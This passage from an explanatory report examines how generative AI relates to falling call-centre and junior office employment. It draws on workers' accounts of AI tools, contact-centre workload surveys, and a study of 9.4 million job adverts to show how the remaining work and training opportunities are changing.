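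No single explanation other than generative AI fits all the evidence. Low demand would reduce hiring in many kinds of office work, and offshoring would leave the total number of jobs worldwide roughly unchanged. Generative AI better explains why call centres have fallen behind other office jobs and why young workers have lost ground in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. But all these explanations can be partly right, and none of the studies measures how much each contributed to the job losses.

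### How the remaining work has changed

Many workers have kept their jobs but now do different work. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 85% of service leaders were adding responsibilities to frontline roles. In the 2026 survey, more than half had hired specialists to support AI projects. Some of the new jobs involve testing software or taking over conversations it cannot finish, but these jobs may require skills that call-centre workers have had no chance to learn.

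Workers' accounts are mixed. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* summarises interviews by the American broadcaster CNBC. Kaylee Harris, who handles credit-card enquiries, said AI gave her more time to focus on each customer. Shannon, a telecoms worker in Cardiff, said she wrote her own notes when the AI's version contained errors, which means she sometimes has to check the AI's notes and then do the work it was supposed to save her.

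Amanda Jones, a researcher at King's College London, told CNBC that routine exchanges give workers a brief mental pause between difficult ones. If software handles the routine exchanges, a shift of the same length may become more tiring, even if the worker speaks to fewer customers.

In autumn 2025, the software company MaxContact surveyed 300 British contact-centre decision-makers, and 52.6% said workloads had risen over the previous year, up from 42% in the survey before. Two-thirds said their organisations were using or testing AI. The survey did not include the workers themselves, and it does not show whether AI, staff shortages or more customers caused the increase.

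Job adverts suggest that employers are redesigning jobs as well as recruiting less. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American adverts across all occupations from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and judge which ones generative AI could substantially speed up. The share of such tasks fell after mid-2023. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different kinds of jobs, 39.5% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from the combination of the two. Both kinds of change mattered for junior jobs, so newcomers may find fewer openings of the old kind and different tasks in those that remain.

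This could make it harder to learn the work. New employees can practise on password resets and delivery questions before handling disputed bills, but companies automate the easier queries first. An AI assistant may partly make up for the lost practice, since newcomers at the software firm's help desk improved much faster with one. However, they learned on ordinary customer queries, and the study did not test whether the tool would help as much if a new worker's first calls were all difficult.
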